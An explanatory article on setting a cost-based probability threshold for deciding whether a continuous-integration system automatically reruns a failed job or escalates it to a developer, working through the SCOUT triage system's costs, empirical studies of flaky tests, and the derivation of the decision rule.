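# Rerun or escalate: setting a probability threshold from unequal error costs

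## The decision and what it requires

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of building and testing software automatically each time a developer changes it. Each change starts a series of jobs on a pool of servers. One job compiles the code, others run tests, and another packages the result. Developers use a job's success or failure to decide whether to move on or stop and look for a mistake. Large projects run many jobs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran up to 40,000 on a weekday in 2018, according to *When Life Gives You Oranges* (Lampel, Just and colleagues, 2021).

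Suppose a test job fails because its database queries returned answers that didn't match the expected ones. The CI system can rerun the job on the same code without asking anyone, or it can escalate the failure to a person or a slower diagnostic process. A rerun clears a temporary glitch without involving anyone, but if the code is broken, it wastes machine time and delays the diagnosis. Escalating gets a real fault to a developer at once, but if the failure was a glitch, the developer looks for a fault that isn't there. The system has to choose before the cause of the failure is known, so it needs a probability threshold that accounts for one mistake doing more harm than the other. Spam filtering and medical screening face the same problem.

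### Flaky and persistent failures

A flaky failure goes away when the same job runs again without changes. A persistent failure recurs on every rerun allowed.

Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, examined rerun records from 1,960 open-source Java projects and traced samples of flaky failures to their causes. Many were network faults, such as a connection that times out while a job is downloading a library but works on the next attempt. Others came from lock contention, where two threads need the same resource and the job fails only when they request it in a certain order; a rerun changes the timing. Jobs can also fail when several tasks' memory use peaks at once and exceeds what the machine has, and on the next run the peaks fall at different times.

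Database tests can also be flaky because SQL, the standard query language, does not guarantee the order of the rows a query returns unless the query contains an ORDER BY clause. A test that omits the clause but expects a fixed order passes only when the rows happen to arrive in that order. Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026), in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, found that this was a common mistake in the system tests of SAP HANA, a large commercial database, although concurrency (23% of 559 issue reports) and timeouts (16%) were more frequent causes of flakiness.

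The two labels describe how a job behaves when it runs again, which is what a rerun-or-escalate rule has to predict. Either label can apply whether or not the product has a bug. An expired access token makes a job fail every time until somebody renews it, so the failure is persistent even though the code is fine. Conversely, Berndt and colleagues attributed 36 of their 559 reports to defects in the database itself, and such a defect can vanish on a rerun and still reach customers.

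The labels also depend on the rerun budget, the number of reruns the system allows. Ge and Zhang show a build that failed, failed again on its first rerun and passed on its second. It is labeled persistent if the budget is one rerun and flaky if the budget is two.

The share of job failures that are flaky varies considerably between organisations, so an organisation has to measure its own share to know it. Flaky failures make up 25% of all job failures at the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS, according to *Predicting Intermittent Job Failure Categories for Diagnosis Using Few-Shot Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam, 2026). Lampel and colleagues give 53% for Mozilla, where 16 "sheriffs" sorted failures by hand, in shifts around the clock. Ge and Zhang report about 68%, but only among builds that developers chose to rerun, and developers mostly rerun builds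 they already suspect are flaky.

### From a score to an action

Some current tools decide automatically which failures to retry. *Introducing Smart Retry* (Wang, 2026) describes a plugin for the CI server Jenkins that uses fixed rules to assign each failure to a category (a lost machine, an interrupted code download, a compilation error) and retries only the categories on an approved list. By default it never retries a failure it cannot classify. The monitoring company Datadog offers an AI classifier that reads the failed job's logs and requests a retry if it classifies the failure as transient, up to a maximum number of attempts. The Jenkins plugin produces a category, and Datadog's documentation describes a yes-or-no verdict. Neither gives a probability that an operator could compare with a threshold, even if the operator knows that one kind of error is much worse than the other.

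A classifier can give each failed job a score computed from measurements of the job, with a higher score indicating that the failure is more likely to be flaky. The order of the scores is enough for some purposes, such as sorting a queue. To be used as probabilities, the scores must also be calibrated. For example, about 20% of the failures that score 0.2 should turn out to be flaky. Scores between 0 and 1 are not necessarily calibrated.

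The relevant probability is specific to each failure. Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests*, argue that much research has addressed the wrong question by trying to label whole tests as flaky from their source code. They attribute flakiness to how a test interacts with its surroundings at run time. A test with a long record of random failures can also fail because somebody broke the code, so its record is only part of the evidence about any one failure.

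The user guide of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python, divides classification into two problems. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* gives the example of the weather: estimating the chance of rain is a statistical problem, and whether to take an umbrella is a decision. A threshold, written τ, connects the two. If p is the estimated probability that a failure is flaky, the rule is:

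**rerun if p ≥ τ, otherwise escalate.**

The running case for the arithmetic is SCOUT, a system for triaging failed test runs of distributed databases, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration*. Their costs put τ at about 0.128. Take three failures with invented probabilities:

| Failure | p | Comparison with τ = 0.128 | Action |
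|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing unusual on the machines beforehand | 0.04 | below | escalate |
| B: jobs were queuing somewhat longer than normal | 0.20 | above | rerun |
| C: network delay jumped just before the failure | 0.70 | above | rerun |

The odds are four to one that failure B is persistent, but the rule still calls for a rerun because Zhu and colleagues set the cost of escalating a flaky failure at eight times that of rerunning a persistent one. Scikit-learn's default cut-off of 0.5 would have sent B to a person. That default is suitable when both mistakes have the same cost and the actions themselves have none.

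Once we know whether a failure was flaky, the decision to rerun or escalate falls into one of four cells. Flaky is the positive class, so "positive" means a decision to rerun.

| | Failure is flaky | Failure is persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Rerun** | True positive: a retry passes and nobody is disturbed | False positive: the retries fail too, and diagnosis starts late |
| **Escalate** | False negative: someone investigates a failure that a rerun would have cleared | True negative: the fault goes straight to diagnosis |

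In the table, a false positive means the triage rule mistakenly reran a failure that was never going to clear. The term can mislead readers from software testing, where people often call a flaky failure a "false positive" or "false alarm" of the test.

Raising the threshold τ reduces both correct and mistaken reruns, so false positives fall and false negatives rise. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* works through the same tradeoff for a spam filter. With τ at 0 the system always reruns, and with τ above 1 it always escalates. These constant policies need no classifier. SAP HANA's CI system is close to always rerunning, since every test failure there triggers three repeat runs. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* plots its models against the equivalent medical policies, "treat all" and "treat none".

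A classifier is worth running only if it beats both constant policies, always rerunning and always escalating. Gültekin and colleagues rebuilt two published detectors that read test code and had scored very well on a standard benchmark. After they corrected how the benchmark labelled its non-flaky tests and used separate projects for training and testing, the detectors did no better than a constant prediction. Plain accuracy can hide this kind of failure. In SCOUT's main benchmark, 462 of 3,680 failures are flaky, so a system that always escalates takes the right action 87% of the time but misses every flaky failure.

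### SCOUT: inputs, scorer and data

Zhu and colleagues are partly based at PingCAP, the company behind TiDB, a database that spreads its data over several machines. When a test run fails, SCOUT analyzes the preceding 120 seconds of telemetry, the measurements that the machines and database emit as they run. These fall into 14 families, including processor use, disk latency, network round-trip time, lock waits, deadlocks and queue waits. SCOUT computes the mean, maximum, standard deviation and 95th percentile for each family over that window. It can also use a few facts known before the run, such as the workload and database version, along with how long the test usually takes and how often it has failed.

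SCOUT excludes everything that appears after the moment of failure, including logs and error messages. Zhu and colleagues want to prevent leakage, where a model is trained on information it will not have when it must decide, and so performs better in testing than in use. The exclusion is plainly necessary for the results of later reruns, but it is stricter than the decision requires for error messages, since a message usually exists within moments of the failure. Both the Jenkins plugin and Datadog read that kind of output. SCOUT can decide in about a millisecond because it does not have to parse a log. If too many of the key measurements are missing, the system can disable the automatic rerun and escalate.

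The scorer is a logistic regression, one of the simplest models that produce a number between 0 and 1:

p̂ = σ(w·h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list of inputs for one failure and w is a list of weights learned from past failures. The model multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through σ, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The weights are easy to interpret. In the telemetry model, the 95th percentile of queue wait has a weight of 0.16, so increasing it by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of a flaky failure by e^0.16, or about 1.17, with the other inputs held fixed. Zhu and colleagues fit three versions: State LR uses the telemetry and context measurements, Text LR uses the descriptive facts about the run, and SDJ-LR uses both. Two other components work offline on the records of past reruns, one to calibrate the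 scores and the other to correct for flaky failures that went undetected because the rerun budget was small.

For SCOUT's main benchmark, Zhu and colleagues wrote a program that simulates a database CI system. It generated 12,000 test runs, of which 3,680 failed, with up to eight simulated reruns for each failure. The program picks a fault and its severity for each run, such as packet loss or processor pressure, with no fault as one option. The fault then affects the telemetry, the chance that the run fails and the chance that a rerun passes. The simulator's designers therefore built in the link between telemetry and flakiness that the scorer is meant to discover. The benchmark is good for comparing methods under controlled conditions and, because the outcome of all eight reruns is available, for studying the effect of changing the rerun budget. It cannot establish how strongly telemetry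 and flakiness are linked in a working CI system.

Two other bodies of evidence come from real software. In the first, Zhu and colleagues ran clusters of TiDB versions 7 and 8 and deliberately caused failures by stopping services, restarting storage nodes, and provoking deadlocks and lock timeouts. Of the 341 labelled failures, 194 passed within five reruns. The database and its telemetry are real, but the 57% flaky share depends on which faults the experimenters chose.

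The second is a public record of failures in GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, across 36 repositories of databases and data systems. These failures were not injected. Zhu and colleagues grouped runs of the same workflow on the same version of the code into 36,241 failure episodes and looked for later runs within 24 hours. Only the 3,953 episodes with a later run could be labelled; for the other 32,288, nobody knows what a rerun would have done. The labelled episodes are therefore a selected group, much like Ge and Zhang's rerun builds. They also lack machine telemetry, so they can test the handling of probabilities and thresholds but not SCOUT's central idea of reading the state of the system before it fails. Zhu and colleagues say they have also put SCOUT into production, but the result they cite for this is its response time, and they do not report how often its production reruns were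 correct.

### The order of work

A threshold rule requires costs for the two mistakes and for the rerun itself, all in a common unit, whether that is developer time, money or something more abstract. The threshold follows from those costs by a few lines of algebra. It is a probability, 0.128 in SCOUT's case, so the scores compared with it must be probabilities too. A model that habitually overstates flakiness may give a failure a raw score of 0.2 when the true chance is 0.05, and the rule would then rerun a failure it should escalate. Once the threshold is fixed and the scores are calibrated, models can be compared by what their decisions cost. The labels need checking before anyone trusts that comparison, because "persistent" in the data means only that no rerun passed within the budget. Finally, the finished rule needs to be tested on failures that weren't used to build it, alongside the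 two constant policies of always rerunning and always escalating.

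## Pricing the two errors and the rerun

A rerun-or-escalate rule needs four costs, one for each combination of action and failure type. Zhu and colleagues build them from three quantities. The automation overhead, c_auto, is the cost of rerunning automatically. The false-positive cost, c_fp, is the further harm if the rerun failure was persistent. The false-negative cost, c_fn, is the harm of escalating a flaky failure. SCOUT's values are 0.15, 1 and 8 respectively, in arbitrary units.

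| | Failure is flaky | Failure is persistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Rerun** | c_auto = 0.15 | c_auto + c_fp = 1.15 |
| **Escalate** | c_fn = 8 | 0 |

Rerunning a flaky failure costs only the rerun, while rerunning a persistent one also delays its diagnosis. When the system escalates a flaky failure, a developer reads the logs, compares them with the latest change, finds nothing wrong, and often restarts the job by hand. The cost of all this work, including the restart, belongs in c_fn.

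The last cell is zero because we subtracted the cost of diagnosing a real fault from both cells of the persistent column. Somebody has to diagnose the fault whichever action the system takes first, and the choice of action depends only on the difference between the cells. If a diagnosis costs 20 units, escalating a persistent failure costs 20 and rerunning it costs 21.15, so the difference is 1.15, as in the table. This works as long as the failure still goes to diagnosis after the reruns have failed, and starting late doesn't make the diagnosis cost more. If the developer has moved on to other work by then and needs longer to find the fault, the extra time belongs in c_fp.

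### Keeping the table coherent

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) says that the wrong action must cost more than the right one in each column of such a table. SCOUT's table meets this condition, since 8 is more than 0.15 and 1.15 is more than 0. A table could fail if each rerun tied up an expensive test bench and cost more than a needless investigation. Escalating would then cost less for every failure, so a classifier wouldn't help. Elkan also notes that multiplying every cell by the same positive number doesn't change the best decisions, so a team can work in dollars or minutes as long as it uses one unit throughout.

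It is harder to measure every cell from the same starting point. Elkan's example of a table that gets this wrong comes with the German credit dataset, a collection of records of loan applicants that researchers use to test classifiers:

| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| **Deny the loan** | 0 | 1 |
| **Approve the loan** | 5 | 0 |

Denying a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both cells in that row should hold the same number. The 1 is a missed profit, measured against having made the loan, while the 5 is a loss measured against the bank's position before the loan.

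Elkan checks the table with two scenarios of four customers each. With one customer in each cell, the bank gains 1 from the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, a net loss of 4. If all four customers borrow and repay, it gains 4. The two outcomes differ by 8, but the table gives them total costs of 6 and 0, which differ by only 6. Measuring every cost from the bank's position before the decision fixes this mismatch. Denying a loan then costs 0 whether or not the customer would have repaid, and approving one costs 5 if the customer defaults and −1 if the customer repays.

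The original table is wrong as bookkeeping, but it leads to the same decisions as the repaired one. Both give the same threshold for approval, a five-in-six chance of repayment, because the repair only subtracts 1 from both cells of the "would repay" column. We got the zero in the triage table by the same kind of subtraction. We can therefore use that table to compare two rules on the same set of failures, but not to tell whether triage cost more in March than in February. The table leaves out diagnosis, and March had more of it if it had more persistent failures.

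Counting the same cost twice changes decisions. Suppose a team credits each successful rerun with the investigation it saved (−8) and also charges 8 for escalating a flaky failure. The advantage of rerunning a flaky failure grows from 7.85 to 15.85, and the threshold drops from 0.128 to 0.068. Machine time is also easy to count twice. Because c_auto already covers the rerun's machine time, c_fp must exclude it. If the system allows several attempts, however, c_fp must include the additional ones, because a persistent failure uses every attempt while a flaky one stops at its first pass.

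### What a rerun and an investigation cost

Zhu and colleagues use 1, 8 and 0.15 as settings for their evaluation and do not derive them from measured costs. The most detailed measurements are in *Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration*, by Leinen, Elsner and colleagues. They studied a commercial product at the German software company CQSE, with about 30 developers and a million lines of code, using five years of work tickets and six months of detailed CI logs. They focused on user interface tests, where most of the flakiness was.

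A CQSE employee checks failures on the main and release branches and logs the time spent. Over six months, the employee spent 25 hours and 52 minutes on 686 failed pipelines (a pipeline is the full series of jobs for one change), or 2 minutes 16 seconds each. CQSE did not want to publish its pay rates, so Leinen and colleagues assumed $150 an hour, which makes $5.67 per investigation. They consider this a low estimate because the average includes infrastructure failures, which are quick to recognise, and leaves out the time a developer needs to get back into interrupted work. They also cite $9.60 per investigated test failure at Microsoft.

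The paper gives the price of an automatic rerun as 0.02 cents in the abstract but $0.02, a hundred times as much, in the introduction. The calculation in the body supports the abstract. A test ran for 19.31 seconds on average, on a machine that cost $0.044 an hour, which comes to $0.000236 per run. At that price, CQSE's 11,063 automatic reruns a month cost about $3, compared with $221 at $0.02 each.

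On these figures, an investigation costs about 24,000 times as much as a rerun, while in SCOUT's table the ratio is 53. Part of the gap arises because CQSE's automatic mechanism repeats a single test, whereas SCOUT repeats a whole job. When CQSE's developers restarted a whole user-interface job by hand, it ran for 36.5 minutes and cost 2.7 cents, which brings the ratio down to about 210.

The dollar figures also help interpret SCOUT's settings. If 8 units are worth $5.67, one unit is worth about 71 cents, or 17 seconds of a developer's time at $150 an hour. A c_fp of 1 thus assumes that delaying the diagnosis of a real fault does almost no harm. That may be true of a failure that would have sat in a queue overnight anyway, but it is much less plausible for one that is blocking a release.

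Leinen and colleagues estimate that flaky tests take at least 2.5% of developers' productive time: 1.1% for investigating failures, 1.3% for repairing the tests and 0.1% for building tools to track them. Only the investigations belong in c_fn, because the team repairs its tests and maintains its tools however the system handles a particular failure. Dividing CQSE's total monthly cost of flaky tests, $5,171, by its roughly 450 failed user-interface pipelines gives more than $11 per failure, twice the cost of the investigation.

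Even $5.67 may overstate the cost of a needless escalation if one investigation explains several failures. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) examined 810 flaky tests from 24 Java projects and found that 75% of them belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests each. If a network fault brings down ten jobs and one developer works out why, each needless escalation costs a tenth of an investigation, plus a share of the time spent recognising that the other nine failures have the same cause.

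The study led CQSE, which had been rerunning most failed user-interface tests once, to raise the limit to five reruns in March 2023. The team now logs the flaky failures and each week examines the tests that cause the most. In the next five months after the change, 449 of 9,417 pipelines needed more than one rerun to get past a flaky failure. Under the old limit, these pipelines would have failed, and investigating them at $5.67 each would have cost about $2,500.

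### Pricing the delay

Leinen and colleagues set the cost of delay to zero because CQSE's developers did not see delay as a problem. That choice greatly affects the cost of a whole-job rerun. Suppose CQSE's triage system reran whole jobs, and a developer who received a flaky failure restarted the job by hand and waited for it. The table below assigns three invented amounts of lost working time to the 36-minute wait. It ignores any further harm from a late diagnosis, so the two rerun cells are equal.

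| Working time lost per wait | Rerun, either type | Escalate a flaky failure | Escalate a persistent failure | Rerun if the chance of flakiness is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.03 | $5.70 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 1 minute | $2.53 | $8.20 | 0 | 31% |
| 5 minutes | $12.53 | $18.20 | 0 | 69% |

The system should rerun almost every failure if developers lose no work time while waiting, but only the failures that are probably flaky if each wait takes five minutes from a developer's work. The price of the machine barely matters in either case. The wait belongs in c_auto because it occurs whether or not the rerun passes. Harm that occurs only when the fault is real, such as colleagues building on broken code in the meantime, belongs in c_fp.

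TELUS is at the other extreme from CQSE. In *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures*, Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025) calculated the cost of flaky failures at TELUS by adding machine time at $0.14 a minute to an engineer's pay of $36 an hour for the whole period between the first failure and the end of the last rerun. Their machine rate is about 190 times CQSE's, but delay still made up at least 99.6% of the cost in each of the 20 most expensive categories of failure. The most expensive category, wrongly set environment variables, cost $444,689 for 673 failures, or about $660 each.

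The TELUS figure of $660 is more than a hundred times CQSE's $5.67, mainly because it includes an engineer's pay for all the time that passes, while CQSE's staff logged the minutes they worked. The TELUS time includes up to 48 hours in which a ticket may wait for the right team. An engineer who can do other work during the wait does not lose all that time, so $660 is better read as an upper limit.

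The category is also a doubtful guide to c_fn. Aïdasso and colleagues label a failure flaky if the job later passes on the same code, but these settings are stored outside the code. If someone corrected the setting between the two runs, an immediate rerun would have failed again, so the failure was persistent for the purpose of deciding whether to rerun.

Two 2026 studies of GitHub Actions measured waiting on a larger scale. Ge and Zhang found that builds with reruns took a median of two hours and a mean of 19 hours from the start of the first run to the end of the last. Other builds took a median of two minutes and a mean of 0.3 hours. The waits added up to 339 years, compared with 31.6 years of computing. These times include the delay before someone manually reruns a failed build. An automatic rerun would avoid this delay, which therefore belongs in the cost of escalating.

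*On the Reruns of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Huang and Lin, 2026) measures time from the rerun instead, so its figures are more useful for estimating the costs in the rerun row. Across 3,320 Java projects in 2023, reruns of whole workflows (a workflow is a project's automated series of jobs) kept people and schedules waiting for a total of about 3.7 years, and 3.2 of those years were spent on reruns that never succeeded. On average, a series of reruns took two hours if it ended in success and seven and a half if it did not. But one project accounted for 757 days of the waiting. Its daily job requested a type of machine that GitHub had withdrawn, and each attempt waited more than a day before GitHub cancelled it. Without that project, the average for unsuccessful series falls to about two hours and 40 minutes. A team that estimates c_fp from its own records should therefore look at the median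 as well as the mean, and set a time limit on reruns before it starts measuring.

Most of this evidence comes from failures that somebody chose to rerun, so the flaky shares reflect that choice. In Huang and Lin's data, 73.6% of the series in which developers reran individual jobs ended in success, compared with 33.9% of those in which a whole workflow ran again. A timer had started more than half of the workflow series, with no human judgement involved. Ge and Zhang's data have the same bias, and only 3.2% of their builds had a rerun at all. The 25% flaky share at TELUS (7,763 of 31,058 failed jobs) is probably too low, because Aïdasso and colleagues count a failure that nobody reran as an ordinary one. A triage system acts on every failure, including those that developers would have recognised as real at a glance. The typical delay and investigation cost could be quite different for that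 wider group.

### Defects that a passing rerun hides

So far, the cell for rerunning a flaky failure includes only the cost of the rerun. According to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026), a common practice is to rerun a failed test and accept the result if one attempt passes. An intermittent product defect can then reach customers.

CQSE's repair records give some idea of how common such defects are. Of 197 repairs to flaky tests, 75% changed only the test, 16% changed both the test and the product, and 9% changed only the product. Up to a quarter of the repairs may have dealt with a real defect, although some of the product changes may only have made the software easier to test. Leinen and colleagues nevertheless set the cost of missed bugs to zero, again because the developers did not see a problem. This is weak evidence, since developers seldom trace a customer's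 bug report to a rerun that passed months earlier. Leinen and colleagues also cite Rahman and Rigby, who found that Firefox builds with failing flaky tests received more crash reports than the average build.

This cost belongs in the top left cell of the table, which becomes c_auto + m. The value of m is the share of flaky failures that come from product defects, multiplied by the chance that escalating would have led to a fix and by the harm if the defect is released. In SCOUT's units, an m of 2 would raise the threshold from 0.128 to 0.164. If m were above 7.85, the table would fail Elkan's test, and the system should escalate even a failure that is certain to be flaky.

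Only a serious defect would push m that high. In SAP HANA's issue reports, about 6% of flakiness came from the database itself. At that share, if every escalation led to a fix, the average defect would have to do about 122 units of harm, 15 times the cost of a needless escalation. At CQSE's 25%, the figure would be about 31 units, or four times the cost. Assuming that every escalation leads to a fix is generous, though, because CQSE's developers usually judge a failure flaky when the failing test doesn't touch the changed code, so they may miss an old intermittent defect as easily as a rerun would. Logging the failures that passed on rerun, with a weekly review like CQSE's, also reduces m, because it gives the team another chance to find the defect.

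Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, report what looks like a much larger danger. They trained a detector on the words in the test code of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, and applied it to failures from 2,000 later builds. When it called a failure flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time, but it also called 1,768 of the 2,320 failures caused by real faults (76%) flaky. These missed faults hardly lowered the 99.2% precision because flaky failures outnumbered real ones by more than 90 to 1.

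Most of the 76% came from the detector's mistakes, although *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) describes it as the loss from ignoring every failure of a flaky test. Tests with no record of flakiness, which the detector had misjudged, accounted for 56 percentage points, and tests with such a record accounted for the other 20. Ignoring known flaky tests would still be harmful. Of the 2,343 tests that revealed a fault during the nine months, 38% also flaked in other builds. In 1,766 of the 2,415 builds with a real fault, every test that caught it had flaked at some other time.

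These losses arise when a team dismisses a failure because a detector calls it flaky. Chromium's CI system reruns each failed test up to five times, and Haben and colleagues counted a fault as real only if every attempt failed. A system that reran those 1,768 failures and then escalated them would still have found all the faults, but later, and c_fp already covers that delay. The study also doesn't measure m, because an intermittent defect was labeled flaky if the test passed on any rerun. The 76% would matter for the table if a system closed persistent failures without escalating them. The harm from each missed fault would then belong in c_fp, and the zero for escalating a persistent failure would no longer hold, because only escalation would lead to a diagnosis.

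## Deriving the threshold

The threshold comes from comparing the average costs of the two actions. Suppose 100 failures each have a 0.20 probability of being flaky, and 20 of them would pass on a rerun. With SCOUT's costs, rerunning all 100 costs 20 × 0.15 for the flaky ones and 80 × 1.15 for the persistent ones, or 95 units. Escalating all 100 costs 20 × 8 = 160 units, because escalating a persistent failure adds no cost. Rerunning therefore has the lower average cost, 0.95 units per failure compared with 1.60 for escalating, even though four out of five reruns fail.

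### The rule, line by line

The expected cost of an action is the sum of its possible costs, each multiplied by its probability. For a failure that has probability p of being flaky, the two expected costs are:

Rerun: p·c_auto + (1 − p)·(c_auto + c_fp) = c_auto + (1 − p)·c_fp

Escalate: p·c_fn + (1 − p)·0 = p·c_fn

Rerunning costs no more than escalating when

c_auto + (1 − p)·c_fp ≤ p·c_fn.

Multiplying out the bracket gives

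c_auto + c_fp − p·c_fp ≤ p·c_fn,

and moving the terms with p to the right gives

c_auto + c_fp ≤ p·(c_fp + c_fn).

Dividing by c_fp + c_fn, which is positive, leaves the rule that Zhu and colleagues use:

**rerun if p ≥ τ\* = (c_auto + c_fp) / (c_fp + c_fn).**

With costs of 1, 8 and 0.15, τ\* is 1.15/9, or 0.128. At p = 0.10, rerunning costs 0.15 + 0.90 = 1.05 and escalating costs 0.80, so the system should escalate. At p = 0.20, rerunning costs 0.95 and escalating costs 1.60, so it should rerun. At the threshold, both actions cost 1.02. A single threshold is enough because as p rises, the cost of rerunning falls and the cost of escalating rises, so the two can be equal at only one value of p.

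The automation overhead affects the threshold because only reruns incur it. A cost that both actions share has no effect, because it adds the same amount to both expected costs and cancels in the comparison. For example, Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, models wearable-device screening for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and includes a fixed screening cost for every person, which cancels. The cost of running SCOUT's classifier would also cancel, since the classifier scores every failure.

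### Any two-by-two table

Elkan gives a formula that works for any table with two actions and two classes, and the lecture slides in SLDS LMU's *Cost-Sensitive Learning* derive it in the same way as above. It depends on two differences, one from each column of the table:

- d_persistent = cost of rerunning a persistent failure − cost of escalating it = 1.15 − 0 = 1.15
- d_flaky = cost of escalating a flaky failure − cost of rerunning it = 8 − 0.15 = 7.85

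Each is the extra cost of taking the wrong action for that type of failure. The threshold is

τ\* = d_persistent / (d_persistent + d_flaky) = 1.15 / (1.15 + 7.85) = 0.128.

The denominator is (c_auto + c_fp) + (c_fn − c_auto), which simplifies to c_fp + c_fn because the overhead, c_auto, cancels. The overhead stays in the numerator, which gives the earlier formula.

Elkan also points out that the best decisions depend only on the ratio of the two differences. For SCOUT it is 7.85/1.15, or about 6.8. A team that can't agree on figures for an investigation or a delay may still agree on how many mistaken reruns it would accept to avoid one needless escalation, which is enough to set the threshold.

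Elkan's reasonableness conditions from the previous section require both differences to be positive. If c_auto is at least as large as c_fn, then d_flaky is zero or negative and τ\* is 1 or more. On a test bench where each rerun cost 10 units, for example, τ\* would be 11/9, and the system should never rerun. The other condition fails if a second failing run is worth at least as much as it costs, perhaps because it records details that speed up the diagnosis. Then c_fp is negative enough to make c_auto + c_fp zero or less, and the system should always rerun.

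Elkan leaves the reader to work out the case where both conditions fail. Solving for p then means dividing by a negative number, which reverses the inequality, so the rule becomes "rerun if p is at most the threshold". This can easily happen by accident. Someone who enters the rerun and escalate rows of SCOUT's table in the wrong order still gets 0.128 from the formula, but applying the usual rule to it would reverse every decision. The mistake is visible in the signs of the two differences but not in the threshold.

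The formula also handles m, the cost of defects that a passing rerun hides. With m included, the expected cost of rerunning becomes c_auto + p·m + (1 − p)·c_fp. Repeating the algebra gives

τ\* = (c_auto + c_fp) / (c_fp + c_fn − m).

The numerator stays the same, because m arises only when the failure is flaky. As m grows, the threshold rises at an increasing rate, reaching 0.23 when m is 4, 0.38 when it is 6, and 1 when it is 7.85. The denominator is negative when m is above 9. An m of 10 gives a threshold of −1.15, which every probability exceeds, so a program that only applied the formula would rerun everything when it should rerun nothing. The program should check that m is less than c_fn − c_auto before it calculates τ\*.

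### How much each cost matters

The table below changes one of SCOUT's costs at a time and leaves the other two alone. The starting threshold is 0.128.

| Cost | τ\* if the cost is halved | τ\* if the cost is doubled |
|---|---|---|
| c_fp, rerunning a persistent failure | 0.076 | 0.215 |
| c_fn, escalating a flaky failure | 0.230 | 0.068 |
| c_auto, each automatic rerun | 0.119 | 0.144 |

The overhead matters least because it makes up only 0.15 of the 1.15 in the numerator. A team should therefore focus on estimating the costs of a needless investigation and a delayed diagnosis. For example, raising c_fp from 1 to 10 for failures that hold up a release would increase the threshold to 10.15/18, or 0.56.

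A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two differences are equal, which means c_fn = c_fp + 2·c_auto. With SCOUT's other costs, a needless escalation would have to cost 1.30 units rather than 8. Choosing a model or a threshold for its accuracy involves the same assumption. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove that maximising accuracy is equivalent to minimising cost when the two errors cost the same. They also found that more than half of the binary classification papers at the 2024 ICML and FAccT conferences reported accuracy.

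Thresholds in other fields change with error costs in the same way. Bench uses thresholds of 0.381, 0.293 and 0.218 for patients whose yearly stroke risk would be 2.5%, 3.7% and 5.5% if screening missed their condition. A higher risk makes a missed case more harmful, so less evidence is needed to refer the patient. The threshold can also be above one half. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) examines whether to keep a donated kidney in the standard allocation sequence or route it outside. When wrongly keeping a kidney in the sequence costs twice as much as wrongly taking it out, the threshold for keeping it there is two-thirds.

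### What a wrong action costs

Subtracting the expected cost of escalating from that of rerunning gives

c_auto + (1 − p)·c_fp − p·c_fn = (c_fp + c_fn)·(τ\* − p).

The difference is positive below the threshold, where rerunning is the wrong action, and negative above it, where escalating is. Either way, the wrong action has an excess cost of

(c_fp + c_fn)·|p − τ\*|,

which is 9·|p − 0.128| for SCOUT. The next table applies this to the three invented failures from the first section and to a fourth, D, that lies almost on the threshold.

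| Failure | p | Cost of rerunning | Cost of escalating | Excess cost of the wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 1.11 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| D | 0.13 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.95 | 1.60 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.45 | 5.60 | 5.15 |

Choosing the wrong action for failure D adds almost nothing to the expected cost, because the two actions have nearly equal expected costs. A single decision can still turn out badly. If the system escalates D and it proves to be flaky, the team incurs the full cost of 8 units. But always rerunning failures like D would cost almost as much in total as always escalating them, through a larger number of smaller losses.

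Choosing the wrong action can cost far more when p is above the threshold than when it is below. The excess cost grows at the same rate in both directions, but p can be at most 0.128 below the threshold and at most 0.872 above it. A mistaken rerun therefore has an excess cost of at most 1.15, at p = 0, and a mistaken escalation has an excess cost of at most 7.85, at p = 1.

*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2010) extends the formula from one case to a whole rule. A rule's average avoidable cost is the average of |p − τ\*| over all cases, with zero counted for each case where the rule takes the right action. Scott scales the costs so that the two differences add up to 1. SCOUT's differences add up to 9, so its average must be multiplied by 9.

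This limits the harm from an error in the estimated probability. An error changes the action only if the estimate and the true probability lie on opposite sides of the threshold, in which case the true probability is closer to the threshold than to the estimate. The excess cost is therefore at most 9 times the size of the error. If the estimates are off by 0.05 on average, the excess cost averages at most 0.45 units per failure, and usually much less, since most errors don't cross the threshold. For example, an estimate of 0.60 for failure C would be off by 0.10 but add no cost, because the action would stay the same.

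Kotłowski and Dembczyński (2015), in *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics*, prove a related bound for models trained with common loss functions, including the one used for logistic regression. As a model's expected training loss approaches the lowest possible value, its avoidable decision cost shrinks towards zero, whatever the costs of the two errors. A team can therefore train the model before settling the error costs, and change only the threshold if those costs change.

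The same formula gives the excess cost of using the wrong threshold. Suppose a team underestimates c_fn by half and uses 0.230 when the right threshold is 0.128. The mistake affects only failures with probabilities between the two, and adds at most 9 × 0.102, or 0.92 units, to the cost of each. With the default threshold of 0.5, the affected range is much wider and the excess cost reaches 3.35 units at its upper end. So a rough estimate of the costs is good enough if few failures have probabilities between the lowest and highest thresholds consistent with that estimate.

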